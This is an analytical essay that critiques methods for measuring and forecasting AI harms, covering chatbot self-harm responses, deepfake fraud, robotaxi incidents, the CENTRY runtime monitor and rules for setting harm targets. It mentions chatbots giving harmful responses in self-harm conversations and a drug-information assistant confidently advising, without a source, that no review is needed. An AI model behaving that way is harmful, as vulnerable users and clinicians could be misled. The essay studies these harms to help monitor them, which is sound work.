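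The harm figures are calculated by multiplying exposure by an assumed share of conversations that go wrong. Dividing harm by exposure just returns that share, so the fall from 0.60 to 0.33 is an assumption, not a finding. Since that fall largely restates OpenAI's own figures, the label relies on OpenAI's claim that chatbots have become safer. The claim may well be right, but this method does not test it.

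Incident databases had almost no effect on the result. They supply only a lower bound, which here is far too low to constrain estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million, so the label would have been the same if both databases had been empty. With the AI Incident Database, the matching script would have abstained because it requires at least three full matches in each period and found only two for 2024.

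The growth in total harm is better supported than the fall in the rate. With these failure shares, harmful responses increased if exposure grew more than 1.8-fold, so the estimate that exposure tripled could be considerably too high and harmful responses would still have increased. If the failure share had not improved, harmful responses would have tripled to 7.2 million.

In an earlier version of the same work, Mengesha and colleagues reached the opposite verdict. They took the harm trend from the OECD's incident monitor, estimated exposure from surveys because they had no company disclosures, and labelled the case Escalating. The label changed when they changed sources, which doesn't prove that either version is wrong but does suggest that the choice of sources matters more here than anything that happened between 2024 and 2025.

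A proper test would need a failure share that doesn't depend on the company. Researchers could send the same few hundred test conversations to every major chatbot each quarter, or auditors could read a random sample of real conversations. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes psychological harm from chatbots as a "standing condition", with no clear beginning and no single incident to isolate. It argues that the useful trigger for a response is an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of such a harm, rather than its mere presence. Recognising an abnormal change requires a reliable baseline, and private developers hold most of the conversations that could provide one.

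### What the simulation adds

A label by itself hides how uncertain the estimates are, so Mengesha and colleagues run a simulation. Each of the four quantities (harm and exposure in each period) gets a best estimate, X̄, and an uncertainty factor, u. The computer then draws possible true values:

X = X̄ × e^(σZ), where σ = ln(u) / 1.96

Z is a random number from the standard bell curve. If the best estimate is 10 million and u is 2, 95 per cent of the draws fall between 5 and 20 million. The draws follow a log-normal distribution, which suits quantities that can't be negative and that an analyst might get wrong by some factor rather than by a fixed amount.

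Every draw gives two trends, one for exposure and one for the harm rate:

ΔE = ln(E₂/E₁)

ΔĤ = ln(H₂/H₁) − ln(E₂/E₁)

A trend counts as flat if it is within 0.05 of zero, which is a change of no more than about 5 per cent. A draw in which either trend is flat is Unclassifiable, and every other draw goes into one of the four cells of the grid. After many thousands of draws, the share of draws in each cell shows how firm the label is.

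For chatbots and self-harm, the reported result is 58.6 per cent Mitigating, 31.6 per cent Unclassifiable and 9.8 per cent Escalating. A direct calculation from the stated inputs gives about 82, 4 and 14 per cent. The results differ because the appendix adds a step called a "directional-confidence adjustment". For each trend, this step takes the absolute difference between the share of draws in which the trend rises and the share in which it falls. The product of the two differences is the total weight that the four trajectories keep, and the rest goes to Unclassifiable.

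In the self-harm case, exposure rises in practically every draw, so its score is about 1. The rate falls in 82 per cent of draws and rises in 14 per cent, which gives 0.68. The trajectories therefore keep 68 per cent of the weight, which they divide in the ratio 82 to 14. The same steps also reproduce the published result for self-driving cars, where the uncertainty factors are 1.1 for harm and 1.5 for mileage:

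| | Share of draws | After the adjustment | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm: Mitigating | 82% | 58% | 58.6% |
| Self-harm: Unclassifiable | 4% | 32% | 31.6% |
| Self-harm: Escalating | 14% | 10% | 9.8% |
| Vehicles: Mitigating | 95.3% | 91.0% | 91% |
| Vehicles: Unclassifiable | 2.5% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Vehicles: Escalating | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.1% |

The adjustment is sensible because, without it, nearly every draw would land in one of the four cells even when the direction of exposure is unclear. If exposure rises in 51 per cent of draws and falls in 49 per cent, for example, the analyst knows almost nothing about its direction.

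The drawback is that the reported figures look like probabilities but no longer are. A reader who sees "58.6% Mitigating" will probably take it as the chance that use rose while the rate fell, but under the model's assumptions that chance is 82 per cent. When the direction of exposure is certain, the Unclassifiable figure is the share of flat draws plus twice the share for the less likely direction of the rate, here 4 plus 28. The software also returns the unadjusted shares, and publishing both sets would be clearer.

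A more serious problem is that the simulation draws harm and exposure independently. That is reasonable for vehicles, where crashes and miles come from different sources. In the self-harm case, harm is estimated by multiplying exposure by a share, so any error in exposure carries over into harm. If there were actually 24 million conversations in 2025, the same method would have estimated 8 million harmful responses, and the rate would still be 0.33. A draw that pairs 24 million conversations with 4 million harmful responses gives a rate of 0.17, which is inconsistent with how harm was estimated.

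Drawing the failure share instead of the harm would fix this inconsistency, but it wouldn't resolve the main doubt. The simulation accounts only for random scatter around a best estimate. If the failure shares are misleading because OpenAI's figures don't represent real conversations, or because other chatbots behave worse, the best estimate is wrong, and more draws won't reveal that.

The results also depend on uncertainty factors that the analyst chooses by judgement, and Mengesha and colleagues say they offer no formal method for setting them. In the vehicle case, raising the factor for mileage from 1.5 to 2 would lower the Mitigating share from 91 to just over 60 per cent. The best estimates matter even more. The earlier version put American self-driving mileage at 78 million in 2024 and 156 million in 2025, instead of 57 and 187 million, and had harm growing by about 85 per cent, so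 harm per mile fell by only 7 or 8 per cent. That version still labelled the case Mitigating, but the later simulation, with the same uncertainty factors, would give those estimates an Unclassifiable share of about 80 per cent.

### Attackers who hide

Self-driving companies know how far their cars travel, and chatbot companies could count conversations. With deliberate misuse, the attacker is the one who knows how many attempts there were. Mengesha and colleagues tried three questions of this kind.

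The question about cyberattacks is how many of the large financial firms that attackers target with the help of AI suffer a data breach, where "large" means at least 1,000 employees. The best source found is Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which pools cases from investigators, insurers and police forces. Between the year to October 2024 and the year to October 2025, recorded breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300.

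The fall at large firms is probably not real. The organisations that contribute to Verizon's data change from year to year, and for about 70 per cent of the financial breaches in both years Verizon did not know the size of the firm. Of the recorded incidents at large firms, 87 per cent were breaches in the earlier year and 96 per cent in the later one. Attackers are unlikely to succeed that often. More likely, firms deal with failed attacks internally and call in outside investigators only when they have lost data. The record therefore leaves out most of the attempts, which are needed for the denominator.

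No source recorded which of these attacks involved AI, either. The researchers assumed that nearly all sophisticated attacks now do. This assumption is defensible, but it turns a question about AI into one about cyberattacks in general. The researchers abstained on both harm and exposure.

Deepfake investment scams have become more dangerous if a larger share of the US residents who encounter one lose money. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, and reported losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. Only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, with reported losses of $632 million. The true number of AI scams is probably much higher, because victims often can't tell that a face or voice was fake, and most never complain. In older surveys, only 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud had reported it to the government or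 a Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation.

The number of attempts is even harder to estimate. Security companies report large increases, such as a 1,300 per cent rise in deepfake fraud attempts at contact centres in a year, but those figures cover other targets and kinds of fraud. Mengesha and colleagues label the case Unclassifiable, but add that attempts have more likely than not grown faster than losses. That would make the case Mitigating and suggest that people are learning to recognise the scams.

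That interpretation doesn't follow, even if the numbers are right. Suppose scammers send 100 million messages one year and find 50,000 victims, then use AI to send a billion the next year and find 75,000. Victims per million messages fall from 500 to 75, but people may be no better at spotting scams. Sending messages has become so cheap that scammers no longer bother to pick promising targets. The average resident is 50% more likely to lose money, yet this would count as Mitigating on the grid.

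Even if every attacker published a log of attempts, the success rate would depend on attackers' choices as well as on how dangerous the technology is, because they pick their targets and volume according to what pays. Victims per 100,000 residents is probably a better measure of danger to the public. The number of residents is well known, although the count of victims still depends on who complains.

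The earlier version used roughly that kind of denominator. The share of American adults who use the internet has been stable at about 96 per cent since 2023, so the number of people scammers could reach was nearly flat. Losses had risen steeply, so the label was Escalating. The scams are the same in both versions, but the earlier version's denominator is the number of people who could receive a scam, while the other's is the number of scams.

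Fraud with cloned voices, in which a caller imitates a relative or a colleague, was also classed as Escalating in the earlier version, again because harm rose sharply against an almost constant population. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that analysts could improve the exposure estimate by combining census data with surveys of whether people have encountered such scams. But surveys can count only the calls that people recognised as scams. If clones become more convincing, fewer people will notice them, and measured exposure could fall while real exposure grows. The harm rate would then appear to rise partly because the survey missed more calls.

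Banks and governments hold some of the missing data. Financial firms have to disclose certain breaches to the authorities, so a regulator might be able to classify the cyberattack question that outsiders can't. Experts could also judge the direction of the trend, although they would be estimating the same hidden attempts.

### Dividing by use or by installed base

Mengesha and colleagues do not distinguish flows from stocks when they measure exposure. They use both flows, such as miles and conversations, and stocks, such as the number of internet users or of places with a certain technology. The same harm can get a different label depending on which kind an analyst picks, as in the two deepfake verdicts.

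Their work on wrongful arrests contains both kinds for a single technology. For exposure, they estimate the share of American jurisdictions where the police have facial-recognition software, which is a measure of the installed base. It rises from about 25 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent in 2024, though these figures extrapolate from surveys that end in 2020. They also mention that police searches with one commercial product doubled over roughly the same period, which is a measure of use. Documented wrongful arrests are too rare to show a trend, at about two a year, so the arrests in this table are hypothetical:

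| | 2023 | 2024 | Change | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrests (hypothetical) | 20 | 30 | Up 50% | |
| Searches (2023 = 100) | 100 | 200 | Up 100% | |
| Jurisdictions with the software | 25% | 27% | Up 8% | |
| Arrests per 100 units of searches | 20 | 15 | Down 25% | Mitigating |
| Arrests per percentage point of jurisdictions | 0.80 | 1.11 | Up 39% | Escalating |

Both calculations are correct. They differ because each police force with the software used it much more in 2024:

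harm per system = harm per use × uses per system

In the example, harm per search fell to 0.75 times its earlier level, while searches per jurisdiction rose to 1.85 times theirs. Multiplying these two factors gives the 39 per cent rise in arrests per jurisdiction. An analyst who has only the installed base can't separate the factors, and would probably conclude that the software had become less accurate when in fact the police were searching more often.

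For the same reason, the two trends Abraham and colleagues report are not comparable, because one is measured per mile driven and the other per available deepfake tool.

For some harms, the installed base is still the better denominator. Searches are the natural thing to count for wrongful arrests, because each arrest requires a search, but a thief can steal stored photographs from a database that nobody searches. If the police stopped searching but kept their databases online, thefts per database would still be a usable rate, while thefts per search would be undefined.

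## Tracking and forecasting a harm over time

A comparison of two years doesn't show how a harm developed in between or where it is heading. Abraham and colleagues address this by applying a method from public health to AI incidents, month by month. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had to act on incomplete case counts, so health agencies classified the epidemic by phase, such as acceleration or decline, and matched their measures to the phase.

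### Six phases

| Phase | Intended meaning | Risk level | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident | No incidents | Any |
| Rare occurrence | Sporadic incidents without sustained growth | Below the lower threshold | Rising |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than deployment | Any | Rising |
| Endemic and unmitigated | Incidents stay at a high level | At or above the upper threshold | Flat or falling |
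| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls contain them | Between the thresholds | Flat or falling |
| Rare and mitigated | Incidents are few and mild because controls work | Below the lower threshold | Flat or falling |

A harm can also move backwards, for example if a safeguard stops working. A month's risk level is how many standard deviations it lies above or below the average of the whole series. The trend is the slope of a line through three months of data, and a slope above 0.05 counts as rising. For vehicles, the stated thresholds are −0.3 and +0.3. The rules overlap slightly, since a low but rising month fits both "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion".

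These rules don't measure mitigation. If a harm stayed at roughly the same level for ten years, a typical month would be close to the average and count as endemic and mitigated, whether there were one incident a month or a thousand, and whether or not anyone had done anything about it.

The rules also work badly with small numbers. The slope of a line through three monthly counts is half the difference between the last month and the first. Even the smallest possible rise, one more incident in the last month than in the first, gives a slope of 0.5, which is ten times the threshold for "rapid expansion".

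The vehicle data average 0.62 incidents a month, with a standard deviation of about 0.87, so even a month with one incident scores about +0.44. Because that score is above average, no month ever counts as rare. The score is also above the stated upper threshold of +0.3, so a month with one incident should count as endemic and unmitigated unless the trend is rising. However, the published results put 26 months in the mitigated phase and 13 in the unmitigated one, which matches an upper threshold of +0.5. According to Abraham and colleagues' sensitivity analysis, all 39 months would be unmitigated with a threshold of +0.3.

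### Correcting for late reports

Because entries arrive late, the latest months always look too quiet. Abraham and colleagues correct for this by nowcasting, which means estimating the present from incomplete data:

estimated incidents = incidents recorded so far / share normally recorded by this point

If 40 per cent of incidents normally appear within a month, 8 recorded incidents become an estimated 20.

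Reports of vehicle incidents appeared on average 170 days after the event. For deepfakes since 2021, the average delay was 17 days and the median was one day. Abraham and colleagues therefore correct for late reports in the last six months of vehicle data and the last four months of deepfake data. Within four months of the event, 97.7 per cent of deepfake incidents had been reported.

Six months is probably too short for vehicles. The curve fitted to the delays has a median of about 17 days but a very long tail, and it implies that about 18 per cent of reports take longer than six months. Many of these may be follow-up articles about incidents already in the database, in which case the count would fall short by less than 18 per cent.

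The correction for deepfakes may be too large. It can multiply the latest month's count by up to five, although the factor used may have been lower. A factor of five assumes that 80 per cent of the month's incidents are still missing. But if half of all incidents appear within a day, nearly half of a month's incidents should be on record when the month ends, and the right factor would be about two.

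A bias also runs in the other direction, because researchers know the delay only for incidents that have already come to light. A recent incident that will take two years to surface is missing from the data on delays, which makes reporting look faster than it is. The correction also leaves a month with no recorded incidents at zero, because it works by multiplying the recorded count.

### Comparing the phases with an official record

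To test the phases, Abraham and colleagues applied the rules separately to vehicle incidents from the news and to the collisions that companies must report to California. The two records gave the same phase in 13 of 85 months, or 15.3 per cent. Given how often each phase occurred in each record, chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa expresses the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement:

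κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.056 / 0.903 = 0.062

This is close to zero, so the phases from news reports are almost useless as a guide to the phases from official records.

Some of the disagreement was unavoidable because the news record had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while California had at least one collision in every month. Even perfect agreement in the other 39 months would have given a kappa of only 0.40. The period is actually 74 months long, as explained earlier. If the analysis counted the extra 11 months as months without incidents, removing them would raise agreement to 13 in 74, or about 18 per cent, but kappa would still be below 0.1.

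With so few incidents, much of the disagreement could be due to chance, so the low kappa doesn't prove that newspapers choose unrepresentative collisions. The official phases are also an imperfect standard. They appear to use the number of collisions rather than collisions per mile, so they can change because companies drove more.

The difference between the records is clearer around October 2023, when Cruise suspended its robotaxis after one of them struck and dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the state record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the news record, the average risk level was 0.37 standard deviations higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The rise was not statistically significant and was probably due to the extra coverage, but anyone relying on the news record could have concluded that the suspension had increased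 the risk.

### One expert reading

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistics alone can't determine the phase. They want panels of experts to decide, using the statistics alongside what they know about the technology and where companies have deployed it. Health agencies use imperfect case counts in the same way.

Abraham and colleagues read the vehicle reports themselves, without convening a panel, and looked for changes in deployment. They set aside incidents involving Teslas because a human was supervising the car. They found three changes: Waymo's first incident in California in February 2016, Cruise's arrival as shown by an incident in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023. They write in their ICML abstract that this expert reading recovers boundaries that the statistics miss.

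The match between the readers' dates and the official collision record is weak evidence for expert panels. An algorithm found five breaks in the official record. The readers' 2022 date is six months after the nearest break, in December 2021, and their 2023 date is two months after the nearest, in August 2023. About three quarters of the months in the period are within six months of a break, so the 2022 match could easily be luck. The readers also knew the industry's history, and nothing suggests that they picked their dates before seeing the official record.

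A more basic problem is that Abraham and colleagues assumed developers avoid making their cars more dangerous, so that the number of incidents depends mainly on miles driven. This is plausible, but monitoring is supposed to test whether it is true. Under this assumption, incident counts could be used to identify companies entering or leaving the market, but not a software update that made every mile riskier. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their approach identifies changes in deployment rather than in underlying risk.

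A better test would have several experts who haven't seen the official record each assign phases from the same incident reports. Researchers could then measure how well the experts' phases agree with one another and with collisions per mile. If the experts disagree about as much as the algorithms do, a panel won't solve the problem.

### Mitigated or unmitigated

Abraham and colleagues apply two sets of rules to deepfakes, which give opposite labels to the 43 months from March 2022. They measure excess risk against a regression that includes their index of available tools. Over that period, excess risk averaged +0.43 standard deviations, between the lower threshold of +0.14 and the upper threshold of +0.54, and was falling very slightly.

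| Rules | Where +0.43 falls | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Six phases | Between the thresholds, with a falling trend | Endemic and mitigated |
| Three phases: dormant, outbreak, endemic | Above +0.14, but not an outbreak | Endemic and unmitigated |

The simpler set has no mitigated phase, so any lasting rise that isn't an outbreak counts as unmitigated. Abraham and colleagues prefer this label because no intervention has been shown to reduce deepfake risk in a lasting way, which is a sensible reason but not part of the rules. The six-phase label also depends on an arbitrary upper threshold, set two standard deviations above the average of the quiet years. At one and a half standard deviations, the threshold would be +0.34 and the same months would count as unmitigated.

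The six phases give even stranger results when the algorithm divides the data into five periods. The last eight months have the most incidents in the data but are labelled "rare and mitigated" because their excess risk is close to average. A 55-month period before October 2021 is labelled "no evidenced occurrence" despite containing about a dozen incidents. A regulator who saw only the labels would badly misunderstand both periods. Publishing the level and trend as numbers, and using "mitigated" only where there is evidence that a control worked, would avoid most of this confusion.

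### Three forecasts for deepfakes

Abraham and colleagues also forecast deepfake incidents for the 12 months after September 2025, using three standard methods:

| Method | How it projects | Incidents a month | 95% interval | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process regression | Returns towards the long-run average | 2.6 | 0–6 | 31 |
| ARIMA | Projects from recent values and errors | 8.8 | 5–12 | 106 |
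| Prophet | Extends the recent trend | 16.4 | 12–21 | 197 |

The highest forecast is more than six times the lowest, and their intervals don't overlap, so at least one of those intervals is far too narrow. Abraham and colleagues give the spread as 46.7 per cent of the highest forecast, but the figures in the table give 84 per cent; 46 per cent is roughly the gap between the top two forecasts. They suggest the average of the three, 9.3 a month, as a central estimate for planning, but sensibly recommend preparing for several scenarios. That average is a compromise between incompatible predictions rather than a likely outcome, because it lies outside the intervals of both the lowest and the highest forecast.

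The forecast year ended in September 2026, so incidents from October 2025 onwards can be used to test the forecasts. A fair comparison would use the date each incident happened, the same software for deciding what counts as a deepfake, and a correction for late entries. A total near 197, for example, would mean that Prophet did best, but it would not show that deepfake tools had become more dangerous. All three methods forecast reported incidents without data on use, availability or press attention, so growth in any of these could produce the same total.

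The vehicle forecast has the same weakness. It predicts a constant 0.8 incidents a month from March 2025 to February 2026. The method gives the newest month a weight of only about 5 per cent, so recent changes barely affect the forecast. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that American self-driving mileage more than tripled from 2024 to 2025. A forecaster who knew that companies were about to expand their fleets would have had good reason to expect more incidents, even if the cars had become safer.

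### Forecasting use and stock separately

A forecast can include both use and what use leaves behind:

harm in month t = u × E(t) + v × S(t)

E(t) is use during the month, and u is the harm per unit of use. S(t) is the stock of defects or copies, which follows the stock equation from the first section, and v is the monthly harm from each item in the stock. If use stops, the harm from use falls to zero at once, but the harm from the stock shrinks only as fast as people remove the items.

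Imagine an AI coding assistant that leads to 100 harmful events a month. Sixty occur while people are using it, such as deleted files, and 40 come from attacks on insecure code that it wrote earlier. Programmers repair a tenth of the insecure code every month, and new code exactly replaces what they repair. Then use either stops or doubles:

| Months after the change | Use stops: harm from use | Use stops: harm from old code | Use doubles: total harm | Use doubles: harm per original unit of use |
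|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 60 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 36 | 164 | 82 |
| 6 | 0 | 21 | 179 | 89 |
| 12 | 0 | 11 | 189 | 94 |

A forecaster who assumes that all the harm comes from current use will predict no attacks after a shutdown, though 360 will eventually follow. A forecaster who assumes that it all comes from a stock of accumulated risk will predict 900, which is far too high.

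When use doubles, harm per unit of use first drops to 82 and then climbs back towards 100, even though the assistant is exactly as dangerous as before. The rate drops because use doubles immediately while the stock of insecure code has hardly grown, and it rises again as the stock catches up. An analyst tracking this rate would see an apparent improvement followed by a long deterioration, and might attribute both to software updates.

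Past incident counts often can't show how much harm comes from current use and how much from accumulated risk. While use is steady, both amounts are constant, so 100 incidents could be 60 from current use and 40 from accumulated risk, or 90 and 10. To separate them, a forecaster needs a direct measure of the accumulated risk or a sudden change in use. Cruise's suspension was such a change, and its collisions nearly disappeared, which suggests that almost all of that harm depended on driving.

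Late reports can be mistaken for a sign of accumulated risk. If newspapers keep publishing stories about old collisions for months after the cars have stopped operating, a series based on publication dates will decline gradually even though the collisions ended at once. Forecasters should therefore date each harm by when it occurred.

### Estimating hidden risk in a single system

Researchers often cannot observe phases or stocks of defects directly, so some treat them as hidden states and infer them from visible events. Abraham and colleagues tried this with six hidden states for vehicles. The monthly counts took only five values, 0 to 4, and the model failed because it fitted its states to individual counts.

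Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a hidden-state model for a different task, monitoring one AI system through its inputs and outputs. The hidden state has four parts: one that changes quickly and describes the current interaction, and three that change slowly and represent risk from the system's data, hardware and model. For each part, the monitor keeps a best estimate and a measure of uncertainty.

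At every step, the monitor predicts the next interaction and compares the prediction with what happens. It then revises its estimates of the hidden states, chooses an intervention if necessary, and adjusts its parameters. The adjustment makes the observed interaction more probable under the model, with a penalty for estimates that move far from the ones carried over from the previous step.

To carry an estimate forward, the monitor averages over all the values that the hidden state might have now and the changes that might follow from each. In the simplest case this gives:

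new mean = A × old mean + b

new variance = A² × old variance + Q

A is the share of the old state that persists, b is the effect of current conditions, including any intervention, and Q is the uncertainty that each step adds. The first line has the same form as the stock equation, with A in place of k and b in place of the additions. The next observation then moves the estimate towards the observed value, and moves it further if the forecast was uncertain or the observation is precise.

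Banerjee and Raju illustrate the process with an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. A clinician asks about taking two drugs together, and the assistant replies, without citing a source, that no special review is needed. The monitor had given such a confident, unsupported answer a probability of 4 per cent. The answer's surprise score is therefore −ln(0.04), or 3.2, above the threshold of 2.5 for further investigation. The score measures how unusual an answer is rather than how risky it is, so it can be high for a harmless answer and will be low for a harmful one that the assistant gives every day.

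The monitor's estimate for data risk is 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.25. It turns this into a rating by calculating the probability that the hidden state is above zero, which is 97.7 per cent. The ratings for hardware and the model are about 1 and 4 per cent. Interventions on the data depend on the rating:

| Data-risk rating | Intervention |
|---|---|
| Up to 30% | None |
| Over 30% and up to 90% | Disable the unreliable source and require an approved one |
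| Over 90% | Also require two approved sources to agree before a confident answer |

The monitor selects the strictest option. It changes which sources the assistant can use, but doesn't write the assistant's answers. In other cases it might limit computing power, switch to a safer model or require human approval.

With A = 0.3 and b = −0.55, the forecast for data risk after the intervention is 0.3 × 0.50 − 0.55 = −0.40, and the rating falls to 2 per cent. Banerjee and Raju chose the value of b, so this fall is an assumption. If the next observation pointed to a state of +0.60 and was as uncertain as the forecast, the updated estimate would be halfway between the two, at +0.10, and the rating would go back up to about 77 per cent. Evidence can therefore correct a mistaken belief that an intervention worked.

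The 97.7 per cent rating is the probability that an abstract quantity is positive, though it is easy to misread as the chance of harm. It depends on the ratio of the estimate to its uncertainty, so an estimate of 5.0 with a standard deviation of 2.5 would get the same rating, even though the estimated risk is ten times as large.

Banerjee and Raju have not yet tested the framework experimentally, and every number in the example is invented. They propose four kinds of test:

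- Check how well the monitor predicts interactions that it has not seen before.
- Deliberately damage one component, for example by degrading the data, and see whether the right rating rises while the others stay stable.
- Measure how quickly the monitor detects changes and how often it raises false alarms.
- Compare its interventions with other policies and with no intervention.

The deliberate damage seems the most important of these. To learn which behaviour points to which component, the monitor needs past cases where investigators established the cause, and there may be few of these.

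The guarantees in the framework's 28 theorems depend on demanding conditions. One theorem gives an upper limit on the expected time to detect a lasting rise in risk, but assumes that the monitor knows the size of the new push, b, from the moment it begins. In practice, a monitor would have to discover much of this. Another theorem guarantees that all three risks will stay within their limits over a given period, provided that the monitor's estimated probabilities of exceeding them are accurate. If a 5 per cent chance of failure is spread evenly over three components and ten steps, each probability must be no higher than about 1 in 600. Confirming that such small probabilities are accurate would take thousands of steps in which auditors could establish the true risk.

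Even a reliable version would need separate figures for how much the system is used and how much harm has accumulated outside it, because the ratings could stay the same while either grew.

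## Setting targets for rates, stocks and cumulative totals

Forecasts and measurements are more useful if somebody has decided in advance how much harm is too much. A targeting rule does this by specifying an indicator, its target level, and the action to take when the indicator departs from that level.

Older industries already set limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites an American aviation standard under which failures that prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable. Both standards limit a rate, but the aviation rate is per hour of use and the nuclear rate is per installed plant per year. Doubling flight-hours therefore doubles the number of failures permitted, while running a nuclear plant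 for twice as many hours leaves its permitted annual risk unchanged.

Companies that develop the most advanced AI models mostly use capability thresholds instead. They require specific safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of performance, for example at finding security holes. Ziosi and colleagues point out that this treats capability as a proxy for risk and does not express how likely or severe the harm would be. It also does not account for how many people use the model or how many copies exist.

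### Four rules

| Rule | Formula | Harm it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum harm rate | H(t) / E(t) ≤ R | Harm that ends with use, when the aim is to make each use safe |
| Maximum total harm | H(t) ≤ M | Harm that ends with use, when the aim is to protect the public as a whole |
| Ceiling on a stock | S(t) ≤ C | Harm from a stock that decays, such as unrepaired defects |
| Budget for additions | a(1) + a(2) + … + a(T) ≤ B | Harm from copies that nobody can withdraw |

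H(t) is the harm in period t. As before, E(t) is exposure, S(t) is the stock and a(t) is the additions to the stock. Someone has to choose the levels R, M, C and B. The required action might be a repair, a limit on use or a recall.

A fixed limit on the harm rate allows a different amount of total harm when use changes. Total harm is the rate multiplied by exposure, so the highest rate that keeps it within M is M / E(t). If use triples, the rate must fall to a third of its old level to keep total harm the same.

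Mengesha and colleagues' estimates for chatbots and self-harm show how hard it is to hold the number of harmful responses steady as exposure grows. Exposure tripled between 2024 and 2025, so keeping harmful responses at the 2024 level of 2.4 million would have required the share of conversations with a harmful response to fall from 60 to 20 per cent. It fell only to 33 per cent, which would have met a target of, say, 40 per cent for the rate but missed a target of 2.4 million harmful responses.

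The result also depends on the period. The inputs behind those annual figures give a different picture for the first and last months:

| | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly US chatbot users | 34 million | 243 million |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm in a week | 51,000 | 365,000 |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 8% |
| Harmful responses in a week | 31,000 | 29,000 |

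Harmful responses probably peaked at around 140,000 a week in July 2025, just before the estimated share of responses that were harmful began to fall. By the end of the year, that share had fallen far enough to offset a sevenfold rise in use. These numbers are as rough as the annual ones, but tracking progress against a monthly or quarterly target would have revealed both the peak and the recovery, which an annual target would have missed.

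A limit on total harm can also discourage a product that makes people safer. Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis should subtract the harm that AI prevents by displacing other causes. Suppose robotaxis injure one person per million miles and the human drivers they replace injure two. If robotaxi mileage grows from 100 million to 300 million miles, robotaxi injuries rise from 100 to 300, but the net number of injuries they prevent also rises from 100 to 300. A limit of 200 robotaxi injuries would stop this growth and leave more people hurt. In such cases, it is better to limit the injury rate to at or below the human rate.

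### Ceilings and budgets

A ceiling on a stock limits additions indirectly. Under the stock equation from the first section, the most that people can add in a period is

a(t) ≤ C − k S(t−1)

where k is the share of the old stock that survives. Once the stock has reached the ceiling, this becomes (1 − k) C, so people can add only as much as they remove. For a ceiling of 10,000 unrepaired defects:

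| Share repaired each month | New defects allowed each month at the ceiling |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 100 |
| None | 0 |

Under a ceiling on the stock of unrepaired defects, a company that doubles its repair rate can release twice as much faulty code, which gives it a reason to repair. Suppose the ceiling is 10,000 defects, and the company starts with 12,000 and repairs a tenth each month. It can't add any in the first month, because 10,800 will remain. In the second month, repairs reduce the stock to 9,720, so it can add 280.

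The ceiling should depend on how much harm the stock causes. If each defect leads to one harmful event per 1,000 months, and the most anyone will accept is 10 events a month, the ceiling is 10,000 defects.

When nothing leaves a stock, any steady rate of additions will eventually push it past its ceiling. If 4,000 permanent copies exist and the ceiling is 10,000, the remaining budget is 6,000 copies, which would last a year at 500 a month. A budget can also apply to use itself if the aim is to keep the chance of at least one catastrophic accident below some level, because that chance grows with every use.

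A limit on monthly additions may not contain a stock. A limit of 100 a month holds the stock to 1,000 if a tenth of it disappears each month, but if nothing disappears, the stock reaches 12,000 after ten years and keeps growing. A budget for the cumulative total can be too strict when the stock decays. Two years after a company has used up a budget of 10,000 defects, fewer than 800 would remain if it repaired a tenth of the remainder each month, yet the budget would still allow no more.

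### Prices and quantities

Economists have studied a similar choice for pollution. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares two ways for a regulator to control an activity. The regulator can set a price, such as a tax on each tonne of pollution, and let companies decide how much to emit. Or it can set a quantity, such as a cap on emissions, and let companies bear whatever that costs.

If the regulator knew exactly what it costs to reduce pollution, both methods could give the same result. When it doesn't know, each method goes wrong in its own way. With a tax, companies may emit more or less than the regulator intended. With a cap, emissions come out as intended, but the last reductions may cost much more than they are worth. In the simplest version of the model, the advantage of a price over a quantity is

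Δ = σ² (c − b) / 2c²

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about costs, c is the rate at which each further reduction becomes more expensive, and b is the rate at which each further tonne becomes more damaging. A price is better than a cap if c is greater than b, and worse if c is less than b. If every tonne does the same damage, b is zero, and the regulator can charge companies for that damage. If damage rises sharply at some point, such as the level of pollution that makes a river unfit for swimming, even a small overshoot matters, so a cap is safer.

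The limit on total harm, the stock ceiling and the budget all set quantities. The fourth targeting rule, the rate limit, sets neither a quantity nor a price, although like a price it does not fix the amount of use. Legal liability is probably the nearest thing to a price for AI, because it makes a company pay for each harm.

In Weitzman's model, pollution does its damage in the period when companies emit it. Newell and Pizer (1998), in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, and Hoel and Karp (2001), in *Taxes versus Quotas for a Stock Pollutant*, extended it to pollution that accumulates. Newell and Pizer use the same stock equation as above, and find that a price is better only if c exceeds b multiplied by a factor for persistence. If the damage slope stays constant and cost errors in different years are unrelated, that factor is

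Ω = (1 + r) / (1 + r − k²)

where r is the discount rate, the rate at which the regulator reduces the weight of future harm. With r at 5 per cent:

| Share of the stock that survives each year (k) | Ω |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 4.4 |
| 99% | 15 |
| 100% | 21 |

The result is the same as Weitzman's if no pollution carries over to the next year, but if all of it does, a tax is better only when the cost slope is more than 21 times the damage slope. Hoel and Karp likewise find that slower decay favours quotas. A quota lets the regulator set the future stock exactly, which matters more when mistakes last longer.

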